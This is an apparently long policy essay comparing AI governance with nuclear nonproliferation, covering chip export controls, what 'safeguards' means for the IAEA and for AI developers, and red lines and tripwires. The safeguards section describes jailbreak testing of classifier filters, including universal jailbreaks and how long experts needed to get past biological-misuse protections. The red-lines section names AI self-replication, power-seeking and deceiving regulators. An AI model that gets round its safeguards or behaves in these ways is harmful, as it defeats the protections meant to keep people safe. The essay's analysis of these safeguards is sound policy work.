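The cap was set in total processing performance (TPP), which scores each chip by its speed. A middle-group country could receive 790 million TPP between 2025 and 2027, or double that under an agreement with Washington. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) converts 790 million TPP to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A company could also buy about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Large cloud providers could build beyond the national cap if they met strict security and reporting conditions, but could put no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one middle-group country.

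The cap had a different goal from a nuclear limit, which can start from the amount of material a bomb requires. It kept middle-group countries behind the companies buying chips by the hundred thousand, and it didn't correspond to any known threshold of danger. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training, so 50,000 of them could in theory do 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 order, in a little over three weeks.

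The control on weights covered "closed" models, meaning those whose developers do not publish the weights. It also applied to models trained abroad on chips subject to American controls.

The groups did not match the NPT's two classes. Of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, three were in the favoured group and two, China and Russia, were under embargo. India, which the NPT has never recognised as a nuclear-weapon state, was again outside the favoured group. The Carnegie Endowment noted that the rule did not mention any way for a country to move from the middle group to the favoured one, and recommended adding one, partly so that the policy would not look designed to exclude the Global South permanently. The NPT's 1967 cut-off has caused resentment for the same reason.

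The framework was never tested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, amid protests from industry and American allies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster to the rule that eventually replaced it.

### Chip controls after the framework

The older restrictions on arms-embargoed countries, which date from October 2022, stayed in place. In December 2025 Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, urged a Senate subcommittee to keep them tight and to resist sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 (Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). But six weeks later the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for the H200 and similar chips, and began to consider applications case by case. According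 to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the conditions include sufficient supply in the United States and testing by an American third party.

After the May 2025 announcement, it was also unclear whether sellers needed a licence to supply chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary outside China, for example in Malaysia. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance that they did, because the requirement was older than the Diffusion Framework and had never lapsed. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that it was unclear how many chips had been shipped in the meantime.

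A Chinese company can train a model without importing chips by renting computing remotely from a data centre in another country and downloading the weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, is the first of these rules to address this directly. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide if it knows that the centre will supply a significant volume of computing to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Officials will decide applications case by case, and the rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

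Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, counted across linked data centres. That is about 760 H100s at the conversion rate used in the old country caps. Those chips would need more than four years to do 10²⁶ operations, even at their theoretical maximum speed, so the rule covers customers with far too few chips to train a frontier model on them.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on. It exempts shipments to American-owned companies in those countries, subject to reporting. It formally rescinds the Diffusion Framework, including the licence requirement for model weights. Even without that requirement, the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw its two most advanced models.

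### "Diffusion" and "national security"

Officials mostly describe these rules in other terms. The preamble to the 2025 framework opens with the aim of regulating "the global diffusion" of advanced models and large clusters of chips, and justifies this by "national security and foreign policy interests". The press release for the 2026 rule, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), also appeals to national security. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI of every kind, so it has none of the special meaning that Hendrycks and colleagues give it.)

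The framework cites the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 among its statutory authorities. But that citation covers whole parts of the export regulations, which also govern nuclear-related goods, and it predates the addition of AI chips. The 2026 rule uses "diversion" to mean chips reaching the wrong buyer. The IAEA also uses the word, for nuclear material that leaves peaceful use, but export officials apply it to any kind of goods.

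"Diffusion" was probably chosen over "proliferation" for commercial reasons. "Proliferation" implies that the spread of a technology is itself harmful, and the American government wants its companies to sell chips and AI services abroad. In January 2025 the government treated diffusion as something to regulate, but by December Chhabra was describing a "competition for global diffusion" that the United States had to win.

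An earlier survey of policy options by the Carnegie Endowment (2024) described nonproliferation under another name, a "strategy of control" that would keep cutting-edge AI within "a small club of U.S. allies". That group is much smaller than the one Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind.

### Where the comparison with uranium fails

Model weights are a file, so they are easier to move across a border unnoticed than reactors, centrifuges or fuel. Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that very little can stop an openly released model from spreading, and that anyone who has it can cheaply remove its guardrails with some further training. Even a closed model may spread after a single successful theft.

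The Diffusion Framework conceded much of this. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* points out that the rule did not restrict open-weight models. The rule also exempted any closed model trained with less computing power than it would take to match the best open-weight model. The control would therefore have covered less each time a developer, possibly a Chinese lab, released a stronger open-weight model, whereas nuclear suppliers do not relax their rules on centrifuges when another country acquires nuclear weapons.

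Civil and military uses are also harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. Klyman and Piliero observe that a country can run a power reactor on imported fuel without ever enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, and that the United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries on roughly that basis. They go a little far in claiming that these two processes have no peaceful purpose, since France extracts plutonium from spent fuel to use in civilian reactors. But the distinction is clear enough to write into an agreement. AI models allow no such distinction, because the same system might help a chemist find a drug and a terrorist make a nerve agent.

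This affects the bargain as well as enforcement. The NPT can offer civil technology in exchange for giving up military technology because the two can be partly separated. But a government that hands over a model's weights makes all of the model's uses available. It could instead offer supervised access through a company's servers, and O'Keefe's suggestions include subsidised access, but the receiving country would then depend on a service that the supplier can switch off.

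Horowitz and Kahn add that a state either has the advantage of nuclear weapons or lacks it, because even a crude old bomb transforms its position. The value of AI, they argue, rises gradually with performance, and a country with last year's model still has most of the benefit. They allow that a superintelligence might be an exception and give its first owner a lasting lead. Hendrycks and colleagues start from that possibility, so much of the disagreement is about whether such a system is likely.

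Export controls may only delay opponents, and delay matters more against some than others. A government competing with a rival state gains from any lead it can keep, even six months. Against terrorists, the lead hardly matters. Once a freely available model is good enough to help make a weapon, they have what they need, however much better the closed models have become. Chip controls may postpone that day but can't prevent it, and they are better suited to the rivalry with China than to the terrorist threat for which Hendrycks and colleagues propose them.

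### Rules on behaviour, and resilience

Critics of the nuclear frame generally want governments to assume that capable AI will spread. Klyman and Piliero would limit how states use it. They point out that neither the United States nor China could stop the other from acquiring the means to mount cyberattacks, yet in 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi pledged not to use cyberattacks to steal intellectual property. They suggest a similar pledge against using AI in influence operations, and would require companies to assess a model's risks before deployment. They also favor the approach of the Outer Space Treaty, which makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space. Horowitz and Kahn prefer to work through existing regulators and standards bodies, such as those for aviation and telecommunications.

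In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor contrast nonproliferation with *resilience*, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They count export controls, licences for developers and limits on open weights as nonproliferation. They argue that such measures are hard to enforce because the knowledge is already widespread and the cost of reaching a given level of capability keeps falling. They also think these measures increase fragility, since a world that relies on a handful of closely guarded models is vulnerable when one of them fails or leaks. They would rather put defences where the harm happens, such as email filters, which can catch a phishing message regardless of which model wrote it.

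Each alternative has a gap. A pledge between presidents does nothing about terrorists. Resilience can protect against them, but only where a defence is available, and an email filter is much easier to supply than protection from a new virus. Still, the screening of DNA orders under Biden's 2023 executive order was such a downstream defence, because it could stop a customer no matter which model had given the advice.

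I see no need to treat resilience and chip controls as strict alternatives.

Horowitz and Kahn ask what a government should do with the time it gains from export controls, and strengthening defences is a good answer. Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about fragility applies mainly to limits on open models and much less to limits on chip exports.

### Are chips scarce and traceable?

Defenders of chip controls can accept nearly everything the critics say about weights and still argue that a frontier model first has to be trained, and that chips are physical objects made in a few factories. Chhabra calls access to chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China closes the gap. Citing testimony by American commerce officials, Chhabra put the best American-designed chips at about four times the capability of the best Chinese ones, with production probably a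 hundred times greater. Anthropic has an interest in this argument because it competes with the Chinese labs that the controls would slow. But Chhabra also cites some evidence from the Chinese side. At a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, Xi Jinping admitted to a shortage of "key core technologies" and spoke of the need to "face up to the gap". Chhabra counts advanced chips among the most critical of these gaps, though the quoted words do not mention them.

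Chips may not stay scarce. Horowitz and Kahn expect Chinese companies to catch up eventually, especially since export controls give them a captive market and a reason to try. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips needed for a given result. Chhabra complains that Chinese labs make up for their shortage through "distillation", training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. A lab can do this using the larger model's answers, without obtaining its weights.

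The claim that chips are traceable has held up less well. The United States tightened controls on Central Asia and the Middle East in 2023, partly because of concern about chips reaching China, and smuggling then appeared in Southeast Asia. In May 2025 the Carnegie Endowment predicted that controls on Southeast Asia would push smuggling elsewhere, perhaps to India or Latin America. Eighteen months later the Commerce Department's list of high-risk countries included Brazil.

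Remote access is a deeper problem because chips, unlike uranium, can be used over the internet, so a chip's location is a poor guide to who benefits from it. To enforce the 2026 rule, officials need to know who a data centre's customers are, who owns those customers, and how much computing each one uses. This is closer to detecting money laundering at a bank than to guarding a stockpile, and it relies on data centres to check their own customers. Chips are scarce enough for controls to slow China down, but tracking their use is much harder than you would expect from the comparison with uranium.

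### How much of nonproliferation AI policy borrowed

The word "nonproliferation" is used mainly by people outside government. O'Keefe uses it, as do Hendrycks and colleagues, and both compare chips to uranium. The officials who wrote the chip rules preferred "diffusion" and "national security".

Those officials still borrowed much of the concept. Like nuclear nonproliferation, the Diffusion Framework relied on suppliers' control of a scarce input and divided countries into unequal classes. It lacked most of what the NPT gives in return. Middle-group countries could buy a limited number of chips and negotiate for more, but they got no right to the technology, and the favoured countries did not promise any restraint of their own.

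AI policy borrowed the term "nonproliferation" without creating an institution to go with it. One country's export office wrote the rules and decides on the licences. O'Keefe suggests that an alliance of chip-producing states could initially resemble COCOM, the committee through which Western countries coordinated their export controls during the Cold War. COCOM is a closer match than the NPT for what the United States has done so far, because the countries COCOM targeted had never agreed to its controls. Almost every country without nuclear weapons has signed a treaty promising not to acquire them, but no country in the Diffusion Framework's middle group signed the framework; American officials assigned them to that group. New officials dropped the framework four months later, before anyone had to comply with it.

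## Safeguards: outside inspection or a company's own protections

Export controls limit who can get a technology, while safeguards apply to those who already have it. In the nuclear field, safeguards are an outside agency's checks on whether a government is secretly turning its civilian material into bombs. AI companies use the word for their own protections against other people, usually customers who want dangerous help or thieves who want the model weights.

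| | Nuclear safeguards | Developer safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Who applies them | The IAEA, under a legal agreement | The company that built the model |
| To whom | The state that holds the material | Users, thieves and the company's own staff |
| On what evidence | The state's declarations, which inspectors check on site | The company's tests, plus those of outsiders it invites |
| What follows a failure | The IAEA's board reports the state to the UN | The company decides what to fix and may delay a release |

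### From the 1945 declaration to the IAEA

On 15 November 1945, President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, issued a declaration on atomic energy. They offered to share its industrial uses once "effective enforceable safeguards" against military use were possible (Truman Library, 1945). They wanted a UN commission to propose safeguards "by way of inspection and other means" to protect countries that kept the rules from those that broke them.

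The phrase "by way of inspection" suggests that "safeguards" didn't yet imply inspection on its own. English speakers had used the word for centuries to mean any kind of protection, so the leaders had to specify the kind they wanted. They admitted that no system of safeguards could by itself guarantee that "a nation bent on aggression" would not build atomic weapons.

The IAEA later gave "safeguards" its narrower meaning. According to an IAEA brochure, the agency must now apply safeguards for 190 states and has about 275 inspectors. Most of its information comes from the states themselves. Inspectors check it on site and may also wipe surfaces to collect dust that could contain traces of undeclared work. The agency draws a conclusion about each state every year and reports it to its Board of Governors. The rules are less strict for the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, which choose the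 facilities they offer for inspection. The IAEA inspects some of these.

If the board finds that a state has broken its agreement, it must report the state to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. The VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, counted six such cases up to June 2022. Reporting a state does not always bring it into compliance, and the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) recounts one example. The board found Iran in noncompliance in 2005, and the Security Council then ordered it to suspend uranium enrichment, but Iran did not comply with most of the Council's demands. The board made a second finding in June 2025, the same month that Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites. Since further attacks began on 28 February 2026, the IAEA has stopped almost all its safeguards work in the country. Outside inspection therefore has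 legal force, but it still needs a government willing to let the inspectors in.

### What the AI texts call safeguards

Biden's 2023 executive order, as published in the Federal Register, uses "safeguards" in several senses. The "appropriate safeguards" the government promises to enact against fraud, bias and loss of privacy would be legal rules. The "technical safeguards" in the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model are the developer's own protections, and adding them doesn't exempt a model from the definition. The reason, according to CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, is that further training can remove them, sometimes for a few hundred dollars.

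This is nearly the reverse of the nuclear bargain. A state that accepts IAEA safeguards becomes eligible for nuclear supplies it otherwise couldn't buy, whereas a developer that added technical safeguards got no exemption from the order's reporting rules. The developer had to tell the government how its model performed in safety tests and what it had done about the results, but the order did not provide for anyone to check. CNAS's point applies mainly to public or stolen weights, since a customer who uses a model through the company's servers can't retrain a separate filter running there.

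The summit texts add little. In the 2024 Seoul commitments, companies promise "insider threat safeguards" for unreleased weights, meaning protection against their own employees. The ministers at Seoul listed a model's "implemented safeguards" among the factors to consider in judging its risk, and left developers to implement them.

Anthropic divides its protections into deployment safeguards, which make a released model harder to misuse, and security safeguards, which make the weights harder to steal. It activated a stricter set of both for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model would give significant help with CBRN weapons. The security measures included requiring a second person to approve sensitive access and limiting how fast data could leave the company's systems.

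Nuclear specialists would not call these security measures safeguards. They call guarding material against theft "physical protection", which has its own convention and IAEA recommendations, both listed in the references of the IAEA's *Glossaire des garanties de l’AIEA* (2022). The state and the plant operator provide the fences and guards, and an AI company that protects its weights is doing the operator's job.

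OpenAI's April 2025 framework introduced "Safeguards Reports", which set out a model's protections and the evidence that they work. An internal advisory group reviews each report and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and judges that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. By contrast, a state with a full IAEA agreement can't use a neighbour's lack of inspection as grounds for lighter inspection of its own.

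### From a request to a filter to an outside test

A user might ask Claude for help making a nerve agent and disguise the request as film dialogue. A separate program, called a classifier, scores the request for signs that the user wants help with a weapon, and blocks it if the score is too high. If the request gets through, Claude may still refuse, because Anthropic has trained it to. If Claude begins to answer, a second classifier scores the text as it appears and can cut it off.

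Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), mostly Anthropic researchers, describe this design in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a list of permitted and forbidden material, had a language model generate artificial conversations from it, and trained the classifiers on those conversations. In a test with 10,000 machine-written attacks, the classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the share of ordinary traffic that the model refused by 0.38 percentage points.

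Machine-written attacks are a limited test of a filter, because people can study it and adapt. Anthropic had already offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a single method that would get a model protected by an early version of the filter to answer ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding one, though that version also refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In February 2025, Anthropic put an improved version online for about a week. Of the 339 people who took part, four passed all eight levels of the test, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

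Governments test these protections too. In February 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute, a state research body, published *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems*. It sets out five steps in which a developer states what its safeguards must prevent, describes them, gathers evidence that they work, plans how to keep checking them after release, and explains why these measures are enough. The developer writes the case for its own model, but the institute encourages it to involve outsiders.

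The institute also attacks safeguards by agreement with the companies. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, it reported universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, but the work was getting harder. For two models released six months apart, the time its experts needed to get past the protections against biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. The added difficulty would stop many amateurs, but probably not a determined group with some skill.

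These tests are tougher than the phrase "a company's own protections" may suggest, because the testers are trying to make the company's product fail. But they depend on the company's cooperation, much as inspections in the nuclear-weapon states depend on what those states offer. A jailbreak test can show whether a customer can get round the filter, but not whether the company is using an unfiltered copy of the model for something dangerous. The IAEA's nuclear safeguards exist to detect that kind of misuse by the owner.

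### The French word

If AI drafters had taken "safeguards" from the nuclear rules, translations might show it, because the IAEA's French term is *garanties* and a safeguards agreement is an *accord de garanties*. This equivalent was not fixed at first. The English text of the agency's 1956 Statute has "safeguards designed to ensure", but the French in the IAEA glossary has *mesures visant à garantir* ("measures aimed at guaranteeing") and only then refers to *ces garanties*.

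The official French version of the EU's AI Act also uses *garanties*, for example for the limits on police use of live facial recognition and for the conditions under which developers may process sensitive personal data to correct bias. The EU's 2016 data protection regulation is a much closer source for this wording than the IAEA. It uses *garanties appropriées* for the "appropriate safeguards" that a company needs before it sends personal data abroad, and the AI Act builds on that law.

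The French word *garanties* is ordinary legal language, so it is not evidence for or against nuclear borrowing. It does show that the AI Act's safeguards are partly of a third kind, legal conditions that bind whoever uses the technology. For a chatbot's filters, French writers often prefer *garde-fous*, literally "guardrails", which has no connection with the IAEA. Chinese would be clearer evidence, because the IAEA's Chinese term, *baozhang jiandu*, includes a word for supervision, and a translator would have little reason to use it for a company's filter.

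### "Nuclear-style safeguards" in September 2026

In September 2026, a Reuters headline applied nuclear vocabulary to AI: *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026). The article reported recommendations by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who had both taken part in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019.

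Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Jiang wanted explicit limits to stop AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, as well as a military hotline for AI incidents. If one country's defensive software reacted to something suspicious and the other country mistook the reaction for an attack, officials could call to explain that it was an accident. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has questioned how useful the existing crisis line is, because Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about the February 2023 balloon incident.

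None of these proposals involves inspectors. The word "safeguards" appears only in the headline of the Reuters story. Brookings published the proposals as *Advancing human control of military AI*, and The Jerusalem Post covered them in *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*. The Reuters headline writer evidently meant precautions in general. The proposals include a hotline, so "nuclear-style" works better as a reference to the one Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis than as a reference to the IAEA's work. Each government would restrain its own forces and have to trust the other to do the same, with neither developers nor an outside body applying the safeguards.

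Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals when the story appeared. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that Presidents Trump and Xi ended their Washington summit later that month without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the summit.

### Does the shared word mislead anyone?

A reader who associates "safeguards" with the IAEA may take the claim that a model has "strong safeguards" to mean that someone independent has checked it. The company would then benefit from some of the trust that inspectors have earned, without accepting inspection. The risk is greatest where the two fields meet, for instance when AI executives call for an international agency like the IAEA and also describe the safeguards on their own products.

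The obvious reply is that the general sense of "safeguard" is centuries older and people understand it without trouble. Banks have safeguards against fraud, schools have them against abuse, and in trade law a safeguard is a temporary limit on imports. On this view, the nuclear field gave an everyday word a special meaning, and AI companies are using the everyday one. The 1945 declaration supports this, because it had to add "inspection" to a word that did not already imply it.

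The reply is convincing about the word's origin and mostly convincing about public confusion, since few people know the IAEA's usage. It is less convincing about diplomats. Jiang asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control" because two governments could use identical language to justify different degrees of machine autonomy. The American and Chinese teams in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had already met this problem and built parallel glossaries so that each would know what the other meant, according to the introduction to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*. A treaty that required "appropriate safeguards" on powerful models would risk the same problem, because one government could read the phrase as a duty to admit inspectors and another as a duty to make its companies install filters.

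### Safeguards on the three-level test

AI policy probably didn't even borrow the word "safeguards" from the nuclear field. The order, the Seoul texts and the company frameworks all use it in senses it already had in ordinary English, computer security or data protection law.

In nuclear policy, safeguards are an outsider's checks on the owner. AI developers' safeguards instead assume that the owner can be trusted and that anyone else might be a threat. Outside testing has added some independent evidence about how strong the filter is, but not about how the company behaves.

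The UK's institute is the closest equivalent to the IAEA, with government experts who examine what companies have built. Unlike the IAEA, it has no safeguards agreement that obliges anyone to admit it, and no board that must report noncompliance to the Security Council. Six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors under the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026. These auditors could examine the companies themselves, but the companies will choose and pay them.

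## Red lines and tripwires: limits that call for a response

Red lines and tripwires are both ways of deciding in advance what to do if testers find that a model has become dangerous. A red line forbids something, such as letting an AI system launch a nuclear weapon. A tripwire commits someone to a response once a certain condition holds. For example, a company might promise to strengthen its filters before releasing a model that can talk a novice through making a nerve agent.

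Crossing a red line breaks a rule, but a company whose model reaches a tripwire may have done nothing wrong, as long as it then does what it promised. Writers on AI policy often use "red line" for both, which makes it hard to tell a ban from a promise to take precautions.

### Borders, garrisons and shutdown switches

Diplomats drew red lines long before anyone applied the term to AI, often to limit conventional military forces. In 1976, for example, Israel tolerated Syrian troops in Lebanon on the understanding that they would stay north of a red line in the south of the country.

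Two disputes in 2012 tied the term "red line" to weapons of mass destruction. In August, President Obama told reporters that Syria would cross a red line if it moved or used its chemical weapons. In September, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, held up a drawing of a bomb at the UN General Assembly and drew a red line across it to mark a stage of uranium enrichment that he thought Iran must not complete. Over the following year, Iran kept its stock of medium-enriched uranium below the level people associated with the line, partly by converting some of it for reactor fuel. But it also kept installing centrifuges, which brought it closer to being able to build a bomb.

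Syria openly crossed Obama's line in August 2013, when its forces killed hundreds of people near Damascus with the nerve agent sarin. Obama prepared air strikes and asked Congress to approve them, but set them aside when the United States and Russia agreed on a plan for Syria to give up its declared chemical weapons. Critics accused Obama of failing to carry out a threat. Defenders reply that the plan removed about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which bombing could not have done. Although the crossing was obvious, it had not settled how the United States would respond.

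"Tripwire" has a closer link to nuclear strategy, through deterrence rather than treaties or inspection. During the Cold War the United States kept a few thousand soldiers in West Berlin, far too few to hold the city against the Soviet army. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling explained that these soldiers could die. An American president could hardly ignore their deaths, so an attack on Berlin would probably start a wider war, which might become nuclear. The garrison was supposed to deter the Soviet Union by making the American response close to automatic.

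In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "tripwires" to mean tests that run on an AI system, perhaps without its knowledge, and shut it down if they detect signs of danger. Like the Berlin garrison, these tripwires trigger an automatic response, but they can work without deterring anyone.

European rights groups were using "red lines" in a sense unrelated to weapons. In January 2021 about sixty organisations, led by the network European Digital Rights, asked the European Commission to put red lines in its coming AI law against practices such as biometric mass surveillance and predictive policing. The resulting AI Act bans some of these practices. Many campaigners had wanted a complete ban on live facial recognition in public, but the Act lets police use it only for listed purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. The Act's prohibitions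 are among the few AI red lines that carry a penalty. A company that breaks one risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### Three lists of red lines

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for a conference in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) series. They included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) invokes the Cold War directly, crediting cooperation between scientists and governments with helping to avert "thermonuclear catastrophe". It then proposes five red lines, which would rule out any AI system that:

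- can copy or improve itself unless a human has expressly agreed and takes part
- unduly increases its own power
- makes it substantially easier for anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
- can carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own
- can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines

The red lines on copying, cyberattacks and deception concern what a system is *able* to do, whereas the line on power concerns what it does. A government can obey a limit on actions by deciding, for example, not to let software launch missiles, but a developer may find out what a model is able to do only after training it. A red line around an ability therefore also needs a tripwire, which settles what happens to a model that turns out to have that ability.

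The scientists proposed that governments register large training runs and the most capable models. They also wanted countries' access to global markets to depend on whether an international audit found that their rules met international standards. Developers would have to demonstrate that their systems would not cross the lines. FAR.AI, the research organisation that ran the meeting jointly with a Beijing institute, reports in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) that senior Chinese officials heard the proposal the next day and "expressed enthusiasm". It reports no commitment from them.

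The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society's *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN in September 2025, has far wider backing and much less specific content. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including former heads of state, OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's head of information security. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation. The signatories ask governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, but the campaign endorses no particular line. Its examples are possible bans on *uses*, such as mass surveillance or giving an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons, and on *behaviours*, such as unauthorised self-replication.

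The campaign cites the NPT as proof that rivals can agree on such limits. It suggests that an international body modelled on the IAEA could check compliance, while national governments would license advanced systems and punish violations. At a UN side event that month, the physicist Anthony Aguirre also compared the project to the history of nuclear diplomacy, according to *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly* in Communications of the ACM.

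In December 2025, The Future Society brought 76 experts from 16 countries to London for the Athens Roundtable, a yearly meeting on AI and law, to work out what the red lines might be. Its account of the meeting, *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, came out in 2026. Some of the proposals are more precise than anything in the Global Call. One would ban models from updating their own weights while in use, and another would deny them direct access to large financial services. Others come from the rights tradition, such as a ban on AI deciding criminal sentences. No proposal had every participant's full agreement.

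| Text | What it would forbid | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| IDAIS-Beijing statement, March 2024 | Five abilities or actions of AI systems | National regulators, with an international audit tied to market access |
| Global Call, September 2025 | Left to negotiation, with examples of uses and behaviours | National governments under a treaty, with a body modelled on the IAEA |
| Athens report, 2026 | Proposals in seven areas, from CBRN weapons to criminal justice | Existing regulators, courts and buyers, with licensed private auditors |

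The Athens participants had become more cautious about enforcement. They broadly preferred procurement rules, financing conditions and sector-specific laws, because they expected governments to resist a new binding treaty. For CBRN weapons, several wanted courts to apply existing treaties, including the NPT, to AI. This would use nuclear law more directly than copying the IAEA would, though the NPT binds states and would reach a company only through its government. Participants also discussed licensing private auditors to check models against safety requirements set by governments. A developer that failed might lose its licence to operate.

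The campaign reports that the same six areas of risk "surfaced independently" at every workshop it held, and treats this as a sign of convergence. This is weak evidence, because the campaigners organised the workshops. The report from one of them, in Athens, lists two areas missing from the six, critical infrastructure and human rights. It is also much easier to agree on areas of risk than on where to draw a line. Almost everyone opposes AI helping terrorists build weapons, but when participants in Athens discussed AI self-improvement, they pointed out that companies already use AI to improve AI, so any limit would look arbitrary.

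### The deadline at the end of 2026

Governments are almost certain to miss the Global Call's deadline. The campaigners wanted countries to endorse some first red lines at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, but the New Delhi Declaration doesn't contain the term "red lines". Under their plan, a UN dialogue in Geneva would define the red lines further in July, and by December either the General Assembly or a group of willing ministers would invite or launch treaty negotiations.

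In September the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked the countries that develop AI to agree on red lines, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*. Türk said people widely accept the need for governance and asked, "where is the action?" Later that month the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". While the US holds that position, a treaty would have to leave out the country where many of the leading developers are based.

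The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The channel gives officials someone to call when something goes wrong, but it doesn't forbid anything. The clearest red line between the two countries is a much narrower agreement their presidents made in 2024 that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. It was probably easy to accept because neither government wanted to hand over those decisions anyway, and neither has to prove to the other that it hasn't.

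By late November the UN was working to a later date. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries for a global framework on AI risk within twelve months, which would mean late 2027. Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that governments had yet to agree on, among other things, common baselines for frontier systems and "credible and independent oversight", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The last event on The Future Society's calendar for 2026 is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, hosted by the United States, whose government Kratsios represents.

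### When a company draws the line for a government

States draw red lines for each other and, in the NPT, for themselves. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic, which had a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department, drew two for its own government. According to the Global Call, it refused to remove restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and on fully autonomous weapons. More than a thousand Google and OpenAI employees then signed an open letter urging their companies to hold to the same limits.

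Both restrictions are red lines in the strict sense, because they forbid certain uses regardless of what precautions are taken. The point at issue, whether the contract included them, was also easy to check. Checking whether a customer follows them is harder, especially if the work is secret.

The employees' letter points to the weakness of a red line that only one supplier draws. If Anthropic refuses and another company accepts, the government still gets its surveillance system. Nuclear suppliers had the same problem in the 1970s and dealt with it by agreeing on common export rules. AI companies have no such agreement on military customers, and a government has more power over its own companies than over foreign suppliers.

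### A tripwire worked through in detail

Holden Karnofsky gives the fullest account of AI tripwires. He helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and later joined Anthropic. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, he describes tripwires as part of *if-then commitments*, in which a developer commits to having specific protections in place if a model has a given capability, and to delaying the model if they aren't ready.

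Karnofsky's main example is a model that could replace an expert adviser on weapons. The developer first defines the capability. A model reaches the tripwire if its advice would give an attacker a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The attacker in the example probably has a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The attacker's background matters because a model that gives a chemistry graduate a 10% chance may be useless to someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

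Nobody can run the full experiment as a test, so Karnofsky considers the substitutes that companies use, from laboratory work on a harmless pathogen to written questions, which are the cheapest. He also describes another substitute, in which a human expert plays the AI and advises novices over a messaging app, to find out which steps advice helps with most. Testers could then put the novices' questions to a real model.

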